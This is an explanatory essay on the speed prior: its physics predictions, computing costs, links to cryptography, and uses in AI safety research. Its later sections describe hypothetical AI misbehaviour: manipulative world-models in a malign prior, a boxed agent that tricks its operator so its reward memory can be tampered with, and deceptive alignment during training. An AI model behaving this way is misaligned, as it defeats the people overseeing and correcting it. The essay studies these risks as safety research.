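Schmidhuber predicted that if our universe comes from the speed prior, a short and fast program, a pseudorandom generator, determines when each neutron decays. In standard quantum mechanics, nothing determines this. The program may also connect the decays of neutrons that are far apart. He made the same prediction for measurements on pairs of entangled particles. Such a program could go unnoticed because its output can look random, as the digits of π do even though a very short program prints them.

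He suggested that nobody had found such a pattern because nobody had searched systematically. But he listed reasons why a search might fail even if the pattern exists. Physicists see only part of the data, and someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 will have trouble recognizing the numbers from 1 to 100. The search has no known time limit, so a failed search would not refute the prediction. The program might even prevent observers inside the universe from discovering the generator.

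Wei Dai (2000), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, traced the prediction to the fact that S_Fast penalizes length twice, so that each random bit divides a universe's probability by four. Schmidhuber had answered earlier in the same thread (2000) that the other priors also give a vanishing probability to any truly random universe. Dai replied that this overlooks how many random universes there are. Under the other priors, each additional random bit halves the probability of each universe but doubles the number of universes, so the two effects cancel.

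Dai compared two kinds of program. X contains the laws of physics and reads random bits from the input tape whenever it needs them. Y contains the same laws and a pseudorandom generator, so it is a little longer. Suppose the generator adds 50 bits to the program, the universe needs n random bits, and both programs run for about the same time. There are then 2^n versions of X, one for each string of random bits.

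Under S_Kt, the weight of each version of X is divided by 2^n for its random bits, but there are 2^n versions, so n cancels in their total. X's total weight is 2^50 times Y's because X doesn't need the 50-bit generator. Under S_Fast, the weight of each version is divided by 2^(2n), so the total for X is still divided by 2^n, while Y's weight is divided by only 2^100 for its generator. Y therefore has the greater weight once the universe has needed more than 100 random bits.

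Dai concluded that the penalty for a bit of information should be a factor of two. Otherwise, he wrote, one must accept that the whole history of the universe could theoretically be computed from the information in a single tea leaf. His calculation seems decisive about the penalty on running time. S_Kt has that penalty but gives no general reason to expect pseudorandom generators, so the prediction of such generators comes from the double penalty on length.

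Schmidhuber does have a separate reason to expect generators, because he assumes from the start that the universe is deterministic. In the Serious Science lecture, he explicitly assumes that a computer program produces all the data in the world, without any chance events. He thinks no physical evidence contradicts this.

Later work on entanglement makes the assumption harder to accept. In a Bell test, two distant observers each choose a measurement and perform it on one of two entangled systems. A deterministic model can reproduce the correlations between their results only if it links the measurement chosen in one place to the outcome in the other. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016) proves that if such a model is computable, the correlations allow the observers to signal to each other. The intuition is that an observer who worked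 out the program producing the outcomes could use it to infer what the other had chosen to measure. A deterministic model can avoid such signaling only by being uncomputable, and Schmidhuber's universe must be computable.

Dai had raised a version of this problem on the mailing list in 2002, in a message that Osher Doctorow's *Re: Schmidhuber II implies FTL communications* (2002) quotes in full. The message cites a paper in which Ulvi Yurtsever argues from causality and entanglement that the bits from a quantum coin are almost certainly algorithmically random, so no short program prints them. Dai took this to mean that Schmidhuber's prediction would allow faster-than-light communication.

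Schmidhuber can still say that the generator is too well hidden for anyone to exploit. He expected its patterns to be nonlocal, so a link between distant places would not by itself surprise him. But nobody has found this generator, and to maintain that it exists, he has to accept that faster-than-light signaling is possible in principle.

### Large-scale quantum computing

When Schmidhuber announced his second paper on the speed prior, in 2002, he also predicted that "large scale quantum computation won't work well". The reason is the computing time needed to simulate it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the joint state of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers. For 70 qubits, that is about 10^21. A universe in which a large quantum computer works may therefore require far more steps on a classical reference machine than one in which it fails. In the later lecture,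 Schmidhuber allows that simulations of quantum systems and a method called adiabatic computing may work nicely, but he still expects failure from the universal quantum computers that people want for breaking codes.

The prediction about quantum computers, unlike the one about randomness, follows from the penalty on running time, so it applies to S_Kt as well as S_Fast. It also depends on the reference machine being classical. A quantum reference machine can simulate a working quantum computer quickly, so the prediction no longer follows.

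Dai gave an example, which Finney quotes, of how the choice of prior could affect a decision. A bank's encryption key is worth $4 million to a thief, who can crack it with a quantum computer for $2 million or with a classical computer for $3 million. A thief who believes in the speed prior expects the quantum computer to fail, so he pays the extra million for the classical one. A thief whose prior depends only on program length expects both to work and chooses the quantum computer because it is cheaper. Finney suggested building a small quantum computer to see whether it works.

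By the end of 2026, quantum computers were well past the stage that Finney had in mind. The main obstacle had been errors, which engineers reduce by combining several physical qubits into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a machine with 70 logical qubits that took 15 minutes to do a task that would have taken ordinary data centers years. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% for Quantinuum's Helios processor.

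Other results from the same weeks are more modest. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran two well-known quantum algorithms on logical qubits, and the largest trial of one of them used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones (Quantum.world, *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*, 2026). The researchers did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant, meaning that it would stay reliable despite errors in its parts. Researchers in the field are also still working out what counts as scalable. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) compares ten studies against four conditions that Microsoft and Qolab have proposed.

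Today's quantum computers are a weaker test of the speed prior than they seem, even though, on a plain reading, their success and continuing improvement count against its prediction. The reason is that t(p, x) counts the steps for the whole history of the universe. To reproduce the 70-qubit result, a classical environment program needs about as many extra steps as a supercomputer would perform in some years. A program that computes our universe already has to reproduce the work of every supercomputer on Earth, and probably the behavior of the atoms inside them. The extra steps would hardly change its total, so its weight would stay almost the same. Finney's small quantum computer would have been an even weaker test.

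Suppose instead that a much larger quantum computer runs a computation on 1,000 logical qubits, which has no classical shortcut and takes 2^1000 steps to simulate classically. If the rest of history takes 2^400 steps, including this computation would divide the program's weight by about 2^600. Anyone using the speed prior with a classical reference machine should then be practically certain that the computation will fail.

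A long computing time counts against a hypothesis only if a faster one prints the same observations, so a commenter on *Efficient Induction* goes too far in calling the speed prior "flat-out falsified by the observed extreme computational cost of physics". If the 1,000-qubit machine worked, the programs in which it fails would drop out of the sum. That would leave slow programs that carry out the computation and fast ones that output a fake result. A fake is easy to produce when nobody can check the answer, and according to Rojas no supercomputer could check the 70-qubit calculation in a reasonable time. Factoring a large number is a better test because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Unless there is also a fast classical way to factor, a quantum computer that factored very large numbers would be strong evidence against a speed prior that counts classical steps.

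## What it costs to compute the speed prior's predictions

A predictor has to run environment programs to determine which ones fit the data and how long they take, and it spends most of its time on programs that turn out to be useless.

### Finding one program

Take program A again, which is 20 bits long, needs 1,024 steps and first prints the data in phase 30 of FAST. Filan and colleagues add up the steps of the first k phases and get

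(k − 1) × 2^(k+1) + 2.

For k = 30, this is 29 × 2^31 + 2, or about 62 billion steps. The predictor takes about 61 million times as many steps as the 1,024 for which the speed prior penalizes the hypothesis.

A predictor that happened to try A first would need only 1,024 steps to confirm that A prints the data, and A's weight would be the same.

### How many phases a forecast takes

Finding A isn't enough to make a forecast, because the speed prior is a sum over all programs that print the data. With M, one can never tell how much of the sum is still missing. The speed priors are computable because the amount missing after k phases is bounded.

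For S_Fast, the part still missing after phase k is at most 2^-k. Suppose A and B are the only programs that print x, and the predictor must compute at least 99% of S_Fast(x). Each program contributes 2^-49 over all phases, so S_Fast(x) is 2^-48. The predictor has to continue until 2^-k is at most 1% of that, which happens in phase 55, after about 4 × 10^18 steps. It finds both programs by phase 35, but it needs the next twenty phases to rule out other programs with a substantial share of the weight. It doesn't need the value of S_Fast(x) beforehand, because it can compare 2^-k with the total it has found so far.

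The limit for S_Kt is much weaker. A program that FAST has not completed after k phases either takes more than 2^k steps or is longer than k bits. The slow programs together contribute at most 2^-k, as in the proof of the cap on hard data. The long programs each take at least k + 1 steps, because the machine needs at least one step to read each bit, so by the Kraft inequality they together contribute at most 1/(k + 1). The missing part is therefore at most 2/(k + 1), which shrinks very slowly. To be sure of 99% of S_Kt(x) in the same example, the predictor needs about 208 billion phases. The number of steps this takes has about 63 billion digits, compared with 19 digits for S_Fast.

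The difference arises because S_Fast penalizes length twice. The second penalty divides the weight of any program longer than k bits by more than 2^k, so long programs can be ignored early. Under S_Kt, many long programs could together hold a noticeable share of the weight, and this method has to run them to determine whether they do.

Filan and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the computing time for any string of n bits. A program that contains a copy of the string always exists, so S_Fast(x) can't be much smaller than 2^(-2n), nor S_Kt(x) much smaller than 2^-n. S_Fast therefore needs about 2n phases and S_Kt about 2^n. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the total number of steps is roughly 2^(2n) for S_Fast and 2^(2^n) for S_Kt, ignoring smaller factors. Each extra bit of data multiplies the first number by four and squares the second. For ten bits, the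 first is about a million and the second has 309 digits.

These times fall if a program can print the data in polynomial time:

| Prior | Time to approximate it on any data | Time on data that a program prints in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | exponential | polynomial |
| S_Kt | doubly exponential | exponential |

This is because such data have a higher prior probability, so the predictor can stop earlier. Suppose the 20-bit program q from the previous examples prints n bits in 10n steps. Then S_Fast gives the first n bits a probability of at least 2^-40/(10n). For 1,000 bits, 60 phases are enough to find 99% of S_Fast(x), which takes about 1.4 × 10^20 steps. For 2,000 bits, one more phase is enough, so doubling the data only about doubles the work.

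A forecast also requires the probability of the wrong next bit, which is harder to approximate because it is smaller. Filan and colleagues bound it from below with a program that runs q for n bits and then prints the wrong bit. This program needs about 2 log2 n bits to encode n. Because S_Fast counts length twice, the number of steps may grow by a further factor of about n^4, or a trillion for 1,000 bits, though the total is still polynomial in n.

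S_Kt doesn't benefit as much, because the number of phases it needs is proportional to the running time of q, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases.

All of these are upper bounds, based on one method of approximation. Filan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm approximates either speed prior in polynomial time on all data. This lower bound is far below the upper bounds, and it is unknown whether S_Kt needs doubly exponential time.

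### Bounds on mistakes

The predictor gets accurate forecasts in return for all this computing. Filan and colleagues measure accuracy by a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction. In the simplest case, a wrong guess costs 1 and a right guess costs nothing. They compare the speed prior's predictor with an informed predictor, who knows the source's true probabilities. If L is the informed predictor's expected total loss over n predictions, the other predictor's expected loss is larger by at most

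2D + 2√(L × D).

D is the relative entropy, the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S(x)), where μ(x) is the true probability of the data and S(x) is their probability under the speed prior. If the prior is S_Kt and a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, D grows at most logarithmically with n. L is at most n, so this gives the extra loss of order √(n log n) mentioned earlier.

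Suppose a source prints 1 with probability 3/4, independently each time. The informed predictor always guesses 1 and is wrong about 2,500 times in 10,000. If D is 30 (a made-up value), the S_Kt predictor makes at most about 608 more mistakes than the informed predictor, or 6% of its guesses. Over a million predictions, if D has grown to 40, the limit is about 6,400 more mistakes, or less than 1%.

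With a deterministic source, the informed predictor makes no mistakes, so the bound shrinks to 2D, and D is just -ln S(x). If q prints a million bits in 10 million steps, the limits are as follows:

| Prior | Largest possible number of mistakes in a million predictions (approximate) |
|---|---|
| M | 28 |
| S_Kt | 60 |
| S_Fast | 88 |

The running time of q adds 32 mistakes to the limit for both speed priors, because 10 million steps count as about 23 bits and each bit allows about 1.4 mistakes. S_Fast also counts the 20 bits of q a second time, which adds another 28. Both additions are small compared with a million.

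The same argument fails for S_Fast when the source is random. S_Fast may assign a string a probability of only about the square of its true probability, so the bound on D includes the entropy of the data. For a fair coin, the entropy is about 0.69 nats per toss, which makes the limit on additional mistakes larger than the number of predictions. The bound is therefore useless, and whether S_Fast predicts random sources well remains an open question.

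None of these bounds penalizes the predictor for the time it spends, but they hold only if it finishes its calculation. A predictor with a deadline has to use a faster method instead, and the bounds don't cover that method.

### Data that are cheap to produce and hard to predict

Cryptography suggests that penalizing slow environment programs would not make prediction easier, even though the penalty favors data that are quick to compute.

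A cryptographic pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from truly random bits. "Fast" means running in time polynomial in the length of the seed. By the definition in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a test cannot distinguish the generator's output from truly random bits if its chances of accepting each differ by only a negligible amount.

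The generator's output must also be hard to predict. Suppose a fast predictor could guess each bit from the bits before it and be right 51% of the time. Running it on a long string would distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which it would guess correctly only about half the time. By definition, no fast test can distinguish the two, so no such predictor exists.

Suppose a generator has 172 bits of code and a 128-bit seed (again, made-up lengths) and prints a million bits in 10 million steps. The code and seed together form a 300-bit environment program, whose running time adds only 23 bits to its Levin cost. A predictor that could compute S_Kt exactly would make at most about 450 mistakes in a million guesses, while a fast predictor would make about 500,000. FAST does not finish running the environment program until phase 324, after about 10^100 steps.

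The penalty on running time doesn't help here, because the environment program is short and fast. It has a higher weight than a program that contains a copy of the million bits, but the predictor has difficulty finding it among the other programs of similar length.

This is consistent with the result that S_Fast takes only polynomial time on data that a program prints in polynomial time, because that result is for a fixed program and growing data. The number of steps includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), which is constant when the program is fixed but comes to 2^600 for the 300-bit program. Cryptographers let the length of the seed grow, so the same factor is exponential in that length.

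Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no fast algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a familiar candidate, because inverting it means factoring the product.

Nobody had proved that one-way functions exist when *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* appeared in October 2026. The paper says that we don't yet know whether secure cryptography is possible. Levin's *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* relates extrapolation to the problem of inverting easily computed functions, and similarly says that we have no idea which of the difficulties are intrinsic and which "just reflect our ignorance".

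### If there are no one-way functions

One-way functions make some fast sources unpredictable in practice. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin argued in 1990 that without one-way functions, a fast algorithm could predict every fast source. They called this universal extrapolation. According to slides for a talk on *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, their paper gave only the high-level ideas, and later authors supplied formal statements.

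*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the result for samplers, which are fast programs that take an input and some random bits and print an output. Universal extrapolation is possible if, for every sampler, a fast algorithm given the input and output can produce random bits that could have led to that output, with nearly the same distribution as the bits the sampler used. The algorithm only has to work for infinitely many input lengths. Universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

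To get forecasts this way, suppose the sampler fills the input tape of a universal machine with coin tosses, runs the machine up to a time limit, and prints the first 50 bits of its output. The coin tosses then include the code of an environment program. A predictor who has seen 50 bits of data can use the algorithm to draw random bits that lead to that data, run the machine on them, and read off bit 51. Programs that fit the data turn up in proportion to their weights, so bit 51 is a 1 with about the right probability, and the predictor never has to go through all the programs.

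A time limit excludes slow programs entirely, while the speed prior gives programs less weight the longer they run, but the predictor has the same problem in both cases. It must find the programs that could have printed the data, which means inverting the easily computed function from programs to their outputs.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) built a general theory of learning on this idea in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which many practical problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions do not exist, so neither algorithm designers nor cryptographers benefit. Hirahara and Nanashima argue that Pessiland would be "a wonderland for machine learning", because universal extrapolation could solve a variety of learning tasks there.

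*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) shows that universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if it is mildly hard on average to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a polynomial time limit. "Mildly hard on average" means that every fast algorithm gets this length wrong for some non-negligible share of strings. Predicting data is therefore closely tied to measuring how far they can be compressed within a time limit.

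In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2026), Hirahara and Nanashima constructed a predictor that works for any unknown source running in time t. The predictor runs in time polynomial in t if the time-limited complexity of a string can be computed quickly. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains the construction. The older extrapolation method can take exponential time when the data are "deep", meaning roughly that a time limit makes their shortest description much longer. The depth of the whole sequence can be as large as the length of the source's program.

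Hirahara and Nanashima divide the past data into blocks. To predict within a block, their algorithm gives every candidate program the earlier blocks as advice and requires it to reproduce only the beginning of the current block. The length of the source's program limits the total depth across all blocks, so when there are many blocks, a typical one has very little depth and most forecasts are fast. The forecasts are also accurate at most positions once the data are long enough compared with the source's program.

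Their assumption is strong, because a fast way to estimate this complexity would mean that one-way functions don't exist. If secure cryptography exists, no predictor can have their guarantee. Prediction may still work in practice, because the guarantee has to cover every fast source, including ones designed to be unpredictable, and the sources that forecasters usually meet may be much easier to predict.

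### Sampling is easier than predicting

Drawing data from a speed prior takes very little time, even though predicting with it may be infeasible. Schmidhuber's GUESS starts by tossing a coin to set its budget, and in 99.9% of runs the budget is at most 1,024 steps. But a forecast requires samples that begin with the data already seen. One way to get them is to run GUESS repeatedly and discard all other outputs. In the example with A and B, this would take about 2^48 runs (280 trillion) for each sample kept.

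*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast for a distribution that covers all sources with a given polynomial time limit. Sampling from it takes polynomial time, but sampling continuations of past data is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Voitovych and colleagues found a task for which plain samples are enough. In each round, a learner sees an item from an unknown source, guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and then finds out the right label. The labels follow a fixed rule from a class of limited complexity. They prove that a single algorithm can learn to predict the labels for every source with the given time limit. If the class of rules is fixed and the algorithm can use a subroutine that finds a rule matching given labels, its running time is polynomial in the source's. The learner doesn't need to forecast the items, so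 it can learn even when the source is built from a pseudorandom generator.

The fast algorithm has a weaker guarantee on its mistakes than one that takes exponential time. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the source within the time limit. The bound on the fast algorithm's mistakes includes a term that grows like 2^K × K², while the corresponding term for the exponential-time algorithm grows only like K. If K is 20, the two terms are about 400 million and 20, ignoring constants. The source and its running time are the same in both cases, so the better guarantee comes entirely from extra computing by the learner.

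### A quantum computer for the predictor

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) proposes using a quantum computer to approximate the speed prior. The quantum computer here is only the predictor's hardware, so it doesn't change t(p, x) or the weights. In the debate about physics, it was a possible reference machine, and choosing it would have changed both.

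Catt and Hutter use a shortened version of S_Fast. For data of n bits, it includes only programs of exactly n bits and stops after n² phases. They admit they can't guarantee that this version comes close to the full speed prior. An ordinary computer has to try all 2^n programs in each phase to count those that print the data, which takes on the order of n^4 × 2^n steps in total.

The quantum version uses quantum counting, an algorithm that estimates how many items in a large set have a given property without checking each one. This reduces the number of steps to the order of n^4 × 2^(n/2). For 40 bits of data, the exponential factor drops from about a trillion to about a million.

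Both computers calculate the same quantity, with the same penalties for running time on the classical reference machine, so their predictions differ only by estimation error.

The saving is large, but the time is still exponential. Catt and Hutter describe a second algorithm, which estimates each count from a limited number of trials. It takes about n^4 × 2^(2n) time, which is worse than on an ordinary computer, even though limiting the trials seems to make it exponentially faster. It takes this long because the probabilities it estimates can be as small as 2^-n, and the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Catt and Hutter suspect that their version of the speed prior is as hard to compute as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. If so, a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it is very unlikely.

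Catt and Hutter's third algorithm avoids tiny probabilities by changing what it computes. A normal forecast compares programs that print the past data y and then a continuation with programs that print y. The "quasi-conditional" version places y on the input tape, after the program, so the program only has to copy it. They conjecture that this approximates the normal forecast well enough, but they don't prove it.

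One reason to doubt the conjecture is that, however regular y is, a program that copies y and then prints 0 is about as short as one that copies y and then prints 1. Even if y is 0101…01, these programs do not favor 0 as the next bit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* similarly warns that turning all of the past data into free advice does not guarantee correct extrapolation. Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor avoids this problem by making each program reproduce the beginning of the current block. So the first quantum algorithm reduces the predictor's computation while keeping the prior, whereas the third reduces it by using a different rule.

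Quantum hardware may not make universal prediction efficient either. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) considers a version of the task in which the observations are quantum states. No quantum algorithm can solve this version in polynomial time from a polynomial number of observations if one-way puzzles exist. A quantum computer can quickly generate such puzzles together with their solutions but cannot quickly solve them, and checking a solution may be slow.

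### What an agent has to compute

An agent has to compute more than a predictor because it needs forecasts for many possible courses of action. Catt and Hutter define AIXI-Spd, a version of AIXI that uses the speed prior in place of the Solomonoff prior. It computes a speed-prior probability for every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon.

Two possible actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 10 rounds give about a million such sequences. By Catt and Hutter's formula for an ordinary computer, choosing one action then takes on the order of 10^13 steps, or about 2 × 10^23 with a horizon of 20 rounds. None of these steps count toward t(p, x) in the dualist set-up.

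## Other penalties on computing time that are mistaken for the speed prior

Researchers penalize computing time in several other ways, and some of these are also called the "speed prior". They can be distinguished by whose steps are counted, what a higher count reduces, and who could change the count. The speed prior counts the steps of an environment program, a higher count reduces that program's probability, and the predictor cannot change the count.

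Wikipedia's article on the speed prior blurs the distinction between the environment's computing time and the agent's. It defines a program's complexity as its length plus the logarithm of the "maximum time we are willing to run it". Read literally, this makes the complexity depend on the time limit the predictor chooses.

In the earlier example, program A has 20 bits and runs for 2^10 steps, while program B has 15 bits and runs for 2^20 steps. Their Levin costs are 30 and 35, so S_Kt favors A by 32 to 1. By Wikipedia's wording, someone willing to run any program for 2^20 steps would add 20 to both lengths, which gives 40 for A and 35 for B. The odds are then 32 to 1 for B, the same as under M, because both programs get the same penalty and differ only in length.

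The phrase may come from the time budgets in Schmidhuber's construction. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's version, the monkey types a maximum running time before the program, and a program that has not finished within that time prints nothing. But the maximum is also drawn at random, and the prior adds up the results for every possible maximum. The smallest maximum that lets a program finish is the program's own running time, up to rounding, so the prior doesn't depend on how long anyone is willing to wait.

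### Penalties on world-models

AI safety researchers usually call an environment program a world-model. Some of them have hoped that penalizing slow world-models would solve a problem with the Solomonoff prior raised by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of these universes. Those beings could work out that somebody elsewhere is using the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision. They could then make their universe's program output the data this person has seen so far, followed by bits chosen to manipulate the decision. Since the program is short, the prior would give its forecast significant weight.

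Jessica Taylor gives an example in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. People feed a predictor a string of bits from a sensor and ask for the next bits, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. A good forecast would give people the results of that year's thought in advance. But aliens with plenty of resources could produce the same string many times, each time followed by a message that would let them take over the system that relies on the forecast. They could do this without simulations, by building real planets like Earth, which Taylor calls zoos, and controlling what the person in the room says there.

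A penalty on running time might help because a world-model containing aliens has to compute much more than a world-model of one person in a room. If the aliens think for a thousand simulated years about what to print, the program's running time includes every step of that thinking.

Some made-up numbers show when this works. The last two columns give the cost in bits under each speed prior, and the world-model with the lowest cost has the greatest weight:

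| World-model | Length in bits (cost under M) | Running time | Cost under S_Kt | Cost under S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a room | 200 | 2^60 | 260 | 460 |
| Universe in which aliens evolve | 150 | 2^130 | 280 | 430 |
| Reasoner that works out what aliens would print | 170 | 2^70 | 240 | 410 |

Between the first two rows, M favors the aliens by 2^50 to 1, while S_Kt favors the person by 2^20 to 1. S_Fast still favors the aliens, because it counts length twice and their program is 50 bits shorter. Schmidhuber's original speed prior would therefore protect less well than S_Kt against manipulators who live in simple, slow universes.

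Taylor did not expect a speed prior to solve the problem. She thought a hypothesis could reason abstractly about how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo, without simulating the aliens' universe, and that such reasoning could be both compact and efficient. The hypothesis in the third row of the table is of this kind, and it beats the other two under both speed priors.

One reader asked Taylor whether the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they print, and whether she meant that the many possible zoos, each about as probable as the real Earth, would together outweigh it. The first question is reasonable, because the argument needs a reasoner that can predict a civilization's choice with far less computing than the civilization used to make it. People sometimes predict a rival's decision without simulating the rival's brain, so Taylor's doubt is plausible, but she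 doesn't estimate how long or how slow such a reasoner would be.

Taylor also mentions a much harsher penalty, which she credits to Christiano. In a neural network that doesn't reuse its parameters, each step of computation needs its own parameter, and training has to set that parameter to the right value. Extra computation therefore requires a longer description. If each step added one bit, program A's 1,024 steps would add about 1,024 bits to its penalty instead of 10. Christiano thought networks of this kind were probably safe from manipulators.

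### An agent in a sealed room

In a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen proposed a complete agent design that includes a penalty on world-models. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward. The episode ends when the operator opens the door. BoMAI tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, which is settled by the time the door opens, so it should have no reason to influence anything outside the room.

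This reasoning fails if BoMAI has the wrong beliefs. In one world-model, its reward is the number the operator enters. In another, its reward is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. The two agree as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so no past observation can distinguish them. But an agent that believes the second has a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and having someone change the memory. BoMAI acts on the single world-model it finds most probable, so its choice between these two depends on the prior.

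The original design broke it with a penalty on computing time, which applied to the number of steps that a world-model could use in each episode. Cohen called the result a speed prior in the discussion below his post. In May 2019, he changed the prior's measure of simplicity from the length of a Turing machine's description to the machine's number of states. By February 2020, when the design appeared at the AAAI conference, he and his co-authors had replaced the prior entirely.

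In its current form, the design penalizes memory. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives each world-model two work tapes, a short one with ℓ cells and an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes. Each extra cell on the short tape multiplies the world-model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, a world-model that needs ten more cells than another has about a thousandth of the other's weight, regardless of how many steps either takes.

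This arrangement is meant to favor world-models in which the outside world is frozen during an episode. Nothing from outside can enter the sealed room, so an accurate world-model can compute what happened outside after the episode ends, when its memory is unlimited. A world-model that tracks the outside world during the episode needs a longer tape. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to interfere with it.

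Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless world-models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any accurate but harmful world-model needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, those built for larger environments used more memory.

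In the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) credit Schmidhuber with introducing a prior based on limited time and Filan and colleagues with improving it, but say that their own safety result requires limits on memory. So the published BoMAI doesn't use a speed prior, although readers of the early discussion could easily think it does.

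Most of that discussion was about whether a penalty on time would defeat simulated manipulators. Wei Dai argued that a short program could simulate aliens who predict our world accurately until it suits them to deceive us. Cohen answered that this program would be slow, because it would have to simulate a universe until life evolved and then run the aliens' prediction method inside that simulation instead of directly on the reference machine. He was 97% confident that running the method inside another program would at least double its running time.

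Christiano disagreed because a program could let the aliens write code for the reference machine and then hand control to them, which would remove the slowdown. Dai pointed out that some machines have no instruction for doing this, and Christiano agreed that it depends on the machine. So the protection Cohen hoped for depends on a detail of the reference machine that is unrelated to how dangerous the aliens are.

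Christiano also argued that a program containing a reasoner can be shorter than one that states a fast approximation of physics directly. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down and a fast approximation of them takes 100,000. A program that states the approximation needs all 100,000 bits. A program with a reasoner contains only the 1,000 bits and the reasoner's own code, and the reasoner can then work out the approximation. Cohen replied that the speed prior also contains programs that only do science, and that these should be shorter than programs that do science and later turn against the user. Christiano thought the penalty would work reliably only if it was so severe that running time mattered and simplicity did not, which would rule out reasoners altogether.

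Dai then asked whether any setting of the penalty would make the agent both safe and useful. With an extreme penalty, the best world-model just copies random bits. As the penalty relaxes, BoMAI gets smarter and might eventually become dangerous. Cohen suggested setting a severe penalty and excluding all world-models that use fewer than a certain number of steps per episode. The designers would gradually raise this minimum until the agent performed as well as a human. If a manipulative world-model always takes, for example, twice as long as its honest counterpart, and each increase in the minimum is by less than a factor of two, the agent should reach the honest one first. This works only if the assumed factor is right, and neither Dai nor Cohen had a way to check it.

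Dai also noticed that the penalty applied only once, to the limit on steps per episode, whereas evidence about accuracy accumulates with every episode. BoMAI would therefore end up with the most accurate world-model regardless of the penalty, even if that model was an extremely slow simulation of quantum physics. Cohen accepted that accuracy would dominate in the end, but replied that the penalty only had to decide between equally accurate world-models.

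Throughout this debate, the computing time that counts is the world-model's, not BoMAI's own. Christiano noted that BoMAI's planning method requires a number of world-model evaluations that doubles with each additional step in an episode. An episode of 40 steps requires about a trillion evaluations, and no hypothesis loses any weight because of them.

### Penalties on a trained model

In machine learning, "speed prior" often means a preference for trained models that compute less. An engineer could create this preference by adding a penalty for computation to the training loss. Suppose one network has an error of 0.10 and uses 4 billion operations per input, while another has an error of 0.12 and uses 1 billion. If the penalty adds 0.01 per billion operations, their totals are 0.14 and 0.13, so training favors the second. If the engineer halves the penalty, the totals are 0.12 and 0.125,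 and training favors the first.

A 2022 survey on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, collected the arguments for such penalties. It presented "the speed prior" as a possible technique against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that doing so will later let it pursue some other goal. Much of the argument came from Evan Hubinger, who mentored the survey's writer.

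The hope is that deception takes extra computing. An employee who just wants to finish a task only has to think about the task, while one who is after the boss's job also has to think about how the boss will judge it. If training finds the model that does the least computing for a given level of performance, that model may not do the extra thinking that deception requires.

How much extra computation a model can do without being penalized depends on how the penalty measures computing time. Paul Colognese compared penalizing the largest number of steps on any input with penalizing the average number. Suppose the hardest input needs a billion steps and an easy one needs 100 million. If only the maximum matters, the model can use another 900 million steps on the easy input without increasing the penalty. A penalty on the average would increase with those extra steps.

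Hubinger's main objection concerns minimal circuits, the smallest networks of logic gates that can do a given job. When the tasks are varied enough, the smallest circuit may search for a method each time instead of storing one for every task. The quickest way to search may be to try simple methods first, and a simple method may be deceptive. Penalizing the steps of the search doesn't guarantee that the method it finds is also fast or harmless. Hubinger sketched a proof that if a model could become deceptive on any task in a certain class, somebody could construct a task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. This undermines the claim that the fastest model is always safe, but it doesn't show that deception would be common among fast models in practice. The survey's writer also warned that most of the arguments on both sides lacked formal proofs.

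A penalty on computing time in each episode also has less effect if the model can store results between episodes, because it can then spread its planning over many episodes and do only a little in each.

One reader of the survey found its opening confusing because the speed prior was a specific idea from 2000, long before AI alignment was a field. The reader wrote that fighting deception was a reason for alignment researchers to be interested in the speed prior, but not what it was or why anybody had invented it. The reader suggested calling the general idea "a speed prior". Another commenter agreed that this was probably better, but added that they usually thought of Schmidhuber's version as the default.

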